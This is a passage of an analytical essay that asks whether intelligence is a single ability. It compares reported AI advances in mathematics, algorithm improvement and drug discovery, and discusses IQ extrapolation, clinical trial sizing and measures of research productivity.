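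The same limit applies to extrapolating upwards. At 1 per cent per point, a mind 100 points above average would be worth 2.7 average workers. The calculation went badly wrong for the chimpanzee, but that doesn't show that it also greatly underestimates a superhuman mind. The chimpanzee may fall below a threshold, such as being able to learn from human culture, and a mind above the human range would gain nothing by crossing it again. There might be further thresholds above us, which the plateau in Swedish wages can't rule out. Shortages of other inputs might instead make the extra ability nearly useless, and von Neumann's career can't rule that out.

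The IQ scale also has a practical upper limit. A score gives a person's rank among other people, and an IQ of about 195 would already mean ranking first among eight billion people. An IQ of 300 would correspond to a rank no human has ever held, so we couldn't use that score to work out what a machine could do.

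## Scientific discovery and the limits of thinking

We can't infer from an IQ score what a mind above the human range could do, but we can look at what AI systems have already discovered. It helps to compare sciences that need different things besides thinking. A mathematician can get a long way with time and other people's papers, but a medical researcher also needs patients and has to wait to see whether they get better.

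The sciences also differ in how fast researchers can find out whether they are right:

| Field | How researchers check a result | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | A computer verifies each line of the proof | Hours, for a very long proof |
| Speeding up AI training | They run the new method and time it | About 2 seconds in one contest |
| Early drug discovery | They make the molecule and test it on cells and animals | Weeks or months |
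| Late-stage drug trials | They compare patients on the drug with patients on a placebo | Often a year or more |

### Thirty-two famous problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 had fallen, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four, so the new rate was 16 times as high.

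No AI company chose this list, so it is better evidence than the companies' own selections. But mentions measure how famous a problem is, and AI companies have a reason to work on famous ones. The rate for obscure problems could be quite different.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent covered special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that a single model produced all the results, mostly from a single prompt.

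Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the problems ranged from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. As with other language models, that breadth could come from many separately learned skills, but some of the proofs suggest that these branches of maths are connected. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation made of whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. The result concerns the limits of computers, but its proof depends on two number theory papers from the same release.

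Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a similar case from the mathematician Roman Sauer. A favourite trick of his replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Finding and adapting tricks may therefore be a subproblem that many branches of mathematics share. But Sauer and Sabine Braun had already published a paper that used the trick, so cumulative culture supplied part of the solutions.

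djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A machine might refute a general statement by trying an enormous number of cases until it finds one counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372, or 21 per cent.

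It's harder to say how evenly the model's ability extends across mathematics. It made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. A success rate near 9 per cent in every branch would be good evidence for one mathematical ability, while 30 per cent in combinatorics and 1 per cent in topology would suggest a patchier one. We can't tell which is closer to the truth because OpenAI hasn't released data on the problems the model failed. Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, describes AI progress as jagged even within mathematics.

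An AI's success in mathematics is also a poor guide to its other abilities. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a human can. Sanderson correctly expected the medal to be just another benchmark.

### What a computer can check

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It included 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of theorems declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, quoted in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026).

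Only six weeks earlier, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version, which ruled out exceptions to the hypothesis in a quarter of the region where they could occur. The work between the two results required no new instruments or patients.

Easy checking also helps to produce the ability in the first place, because developers can train a model on problems that a computer can mark. In April 2025, Patel said that these models had memorised basically every known fact but, as far as he knew, hadn't made a single discovery. *Q* (2026), a comparison of discovery rates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes his remark and suggests that the models improved because developers moved from training on human writing to training against results in the real world.

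If that's right, the ability should extend only to work that can be tested. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky meant this as a warning, since making better AI is one of the things that can be tested. His claim is also narrower than the claim that "one trick" is behind both smallpox vaccines and aeroplanes.

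Parts of mathematics fall outside that description. After OpenAI's model solved another famous problem in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's highest honour, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that a new concept is worth studying, and Patel's interview with Sanderson suggests that finding that out can take a century. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but has no doubt that practical uses would follow if mathematicians understood the ideas. Counts of solved problems therefore measure the part of mathematics where AI has the greatest advantage.

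### Between mathematics and medicine

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* arranges the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. Theoretical computer science sits next to mathematics, and physics is closer to the inductive end because experiments have to decide between theories that are all mathematically possible. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, or fragments of text, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is at least 20 times as many as Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result. More thinking wasn't enough, but the theory may be harder to find than the October proofs, so this doesn't show that the attempt failed for lack of data.

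Improving algorithms is a better test, because the experiments take little time or money. If slow experiments were all that held other fields back, AI should have sped up this one as much as it has sped up mathematics. Yet in August METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of progress. In a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, which was not outstanding by the contest's standards. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and METR could attribute none of the gains to AI.

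Other easily tested work had sped up sharply. The developers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. METR offers several possible reasons for the difference. People may be spending far more on finding flaws, AI may be worse at some kinds of problem, or companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Only AI being worse at some kinds of problem would count against the idea that intelligence is a single ability.

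Another of METR's seven measures also changed dramatically within two months. It is the exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known exponent by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. The result is a theorem, though, and nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. It shows again how good AI is at proofs, but not that it is equally good at engineering.

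Early drug discovery relies more on experiments than mathematics does, because chemists have to make each molecule before they can test it. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, had chosen nine molecules for further development by late August, its most in any year. This is evidence that AI can help where experiments take weeks. But the figure comes from one company and counts drug candidates, which may still fail in patients.

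### A year that no design can skip

Insilico's most advanced drug is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK, which AI picked out as a target. Zuojun Xu, the trial's lead investigator, says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If the drug works, AI will have contributed the idea of targeting TNIK as well as speeding up the drug's development.

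The evidence so far comes from a trial of 71 patients. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, average lung capacity had risen by 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The groups were small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that people have for years.

In September 2026 Insilico dosed the first patient in a much larger trial, which aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines in that time. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial, if things go well.

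A better designer could still shorten some of this. For two groups of equal size, a common rule for having a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect is

patients per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

If Insilico splits its patients evenly, 160 per group is enough to detect an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations. A drug that worked twice as well would need only 40 patients per group, and doctors could recruit them sooner. But measuring a year's decline would still take a year. Researchers might find an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that predicts the decline, but they would need long trials to prove that it does.

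### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Medicine and mathematics differ in how much an extra researcher can achieve. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how that has changed over time:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate refers to whatever the research improves, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip. The economists calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

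The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity for chips had fallen by a factor of 18. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while total factor productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. At that rate, a tenfold increase in researchers would offset only about 43 years of decline.

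The most basic objection is that the formula divides a percentage growth rate by the number of researchers. If ten researchers add one unit of knowledge a year to a stock of 100, the stock grows by 1 per cent. When the stock reaches 200, the same unit adds only 0.5 per cent. Measured research productivity has halved, although each researcher discovers as much as before. Bloom and colleagues used percentages because they were testing theories in which a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. The results count against those theories, but they don't show that researchers now have fewer ideas.

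The figure for the whole economy also has the flaws of total factor productivity, so the economists studied chips, crops and medicine separately. Duplication is another problem, because two teams pursuing the same discovery count as twice the effort.

Even if the decline is real, it fits both views of intelligence. Researchers may have made the easier discoveries first, so the same general ability is now applied to harder problems. Or thinking may have become plentiful, while instruments and data now limit progress. In either case, steady growth would require ever more researchers. The measure also counts researchers without accounting for their ability, so it can't be used to predict what abler ones would achieve.

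OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, is some evidence that the ideas in a field may not have run out even when it is reasonable to think so. It covered problems on which nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. A new source of thinking was enough to solve them, without any new instruments. New thinking alone might not be enough for chips, which need an expensive factory as well as a design.

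### One ability or a different mixture in each science

On one reading, the same ability works in every science and only the delays differ. Rentosertib is then slow because drug testing takes time, whatever the quality of the thinking behind it. On the other reading, each science needs its own instruments, data and tacit skill, which people can demonstrate but not fully write down. "Intelligence" then refers to a different mixture in each science, and a great mathematician, human or artificial, may have little to offer a biology laboratory.

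The effects of delay and ability are hard to separate, because slow experiments also slow down learning. A model can attempt millions of checkable mathematics problems during training, but there will never be millions of late-stage drug trials to learn from. So an AI system might be worse at choosing drugs than at proving theorems, even if the same method of learning would work for both.

One way to avoid the delay of gathering new evidence is to look at questions whose evidence has already been collected. MICDE, the University of Michigan's institute for computational science, has started a list of these, *A public registry of machine-reachable scientific problems*. All the listed problems are still open, and four are in theoretical physics. If the models that do best in mathematics also solve these problems in one science after another, without special training for each, that would favour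 a single ability. If progress in each science still had to wait for specialised training or new measurements, however good the models became at mathematics, that would favour separate mixtures of abilities.

Another test would place several models in chemistry, biology and materials science laboratories, giving them equal access to each laboratory's data and equipment. If success depends mostly on one ability, the models should rank in roughly the same order everywhere. If their order changes between sciences, or if they all do well in one laboratory and badly in another, success depends more on a mixture of factors.

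Even a brilliant drug design has to go through trials, so the measure to watch in medicine is how often AI-designed drugs succeed in them. If 50 per cent of human-designed drugs and 70 per cent of AI-designed drugs succeeded in late-stage trials, researchers would need about 93 of each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Rentosertib's result alone therefore won't show whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often.
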